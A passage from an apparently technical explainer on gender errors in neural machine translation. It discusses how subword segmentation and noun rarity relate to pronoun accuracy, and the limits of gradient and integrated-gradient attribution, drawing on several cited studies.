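The French tests also connect gender errors to subword segmentation. The tokenizer kept only 574 of the 3,394 profession nouns whole. In the 2021 study, Wisniewski and colleagues found that the English pronoun was less often correct when the French noun had more pieces:

| Tokens in the French noun | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct English pronoun | 68.7% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 45.2% |

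The follow-up study found a related pattern in the probabilities. For feminine sentences in which the French shows the gender, the model tended to give "her" a higher probability than "his" only if the noun was a single token.

As in the tests of OPUS-MT, the cause may be the nouns' rarity rather than the number of tokens they are split into, since about 29% of the distinct nouns never appear in the training text. Iluz and colleagues found no significant link between token count and accuracy after controlling for frequency, but they counted tokens in the translated nouns, not the source nouns. Comparing French nouns that are equally frequent but split into different numbers of tokens could separate the two explanations.

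If English-Italian models also do worse on rare nouns, the minimal pairs they translate accurately will contain a larger share of common, unsplit nouns than the test set as a whole. Averaging over pieces would then distort the attention maps less, but the maps would provide little evidence about rare professions.

### Scoring source words by their gradients

Gradients can also score source words directly, without using attention heads. Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues did this in *A Tale of Pronouns* (2023), using WinoMT to test the instruction-tuned language models Flan-T5 and mT0 on translation from English into German and Spanish. When a translation had the wrong gender, the pronoun systematically received only a small share of the score for the profession's translation.

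Flan-T5 and mT0 have encoders, so this result is closer to the librarian problem than the EuroLLM results are. It suggests that many errors arise because the pronoun has too little influence on the translated noun. But a word's score combines every route from that word to the output, so it can't show whether the pronoun failed to affect the noun's vector in the encoder or the decoder didn't use gender information that was already there.

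Such scores are also estimates, because a gradient describes the effect of a slight change and replacing "she" with "he" is a large one. Suppose the pronoun's signal $g$ is 1 for "she" and −1 for "he", and the probability of "la" is

$$P(g)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4g}}$$

The swap lowers the probability from 0.982 to 0.018, a change of 0.964. But the curve is almost flat at $g=1$, with a slope of about 0.07, and multiplying that slope by the distance of 2 predicts a change of only 0.14. The gradient is small because the model is already very confident, so a small gradient here doesn't mean that the pronoun hardly matters.

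Integrated gradients reduces this problem by adding up the slopes on a path from a blank input to the real one, so the scores account for the whole change in output. Each word's score still depends on the choice of blank input, and the partly blank sentences on the path are unlike anything the model has seen in training. Swapping the pronoun avoids both difficulties, because each version is an ordinary sentence and the model computes the output in full.

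In *What Triggers my Model?*, Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems (December 2025) used gradient-based scores to examine which words in an English sentence led a translation model to choose one gender over the other when the sentence left a person's gender open. The highest-scoring words overlapped noticeably with the words that people associated with a gender.

The overlap makes the scores plausible as explanations but doesn't show that they are faithful. People may associate "nurse" with women while the model reacts to a verb elsewhere in the sentence. Replacing the high-scoring words and translating again would test the scores directly. Since these sentences contain no pronoun that settles the gender, the study is more informative about a model's default gender choice than about whether it uses "she" to choose the gender of "librarian".
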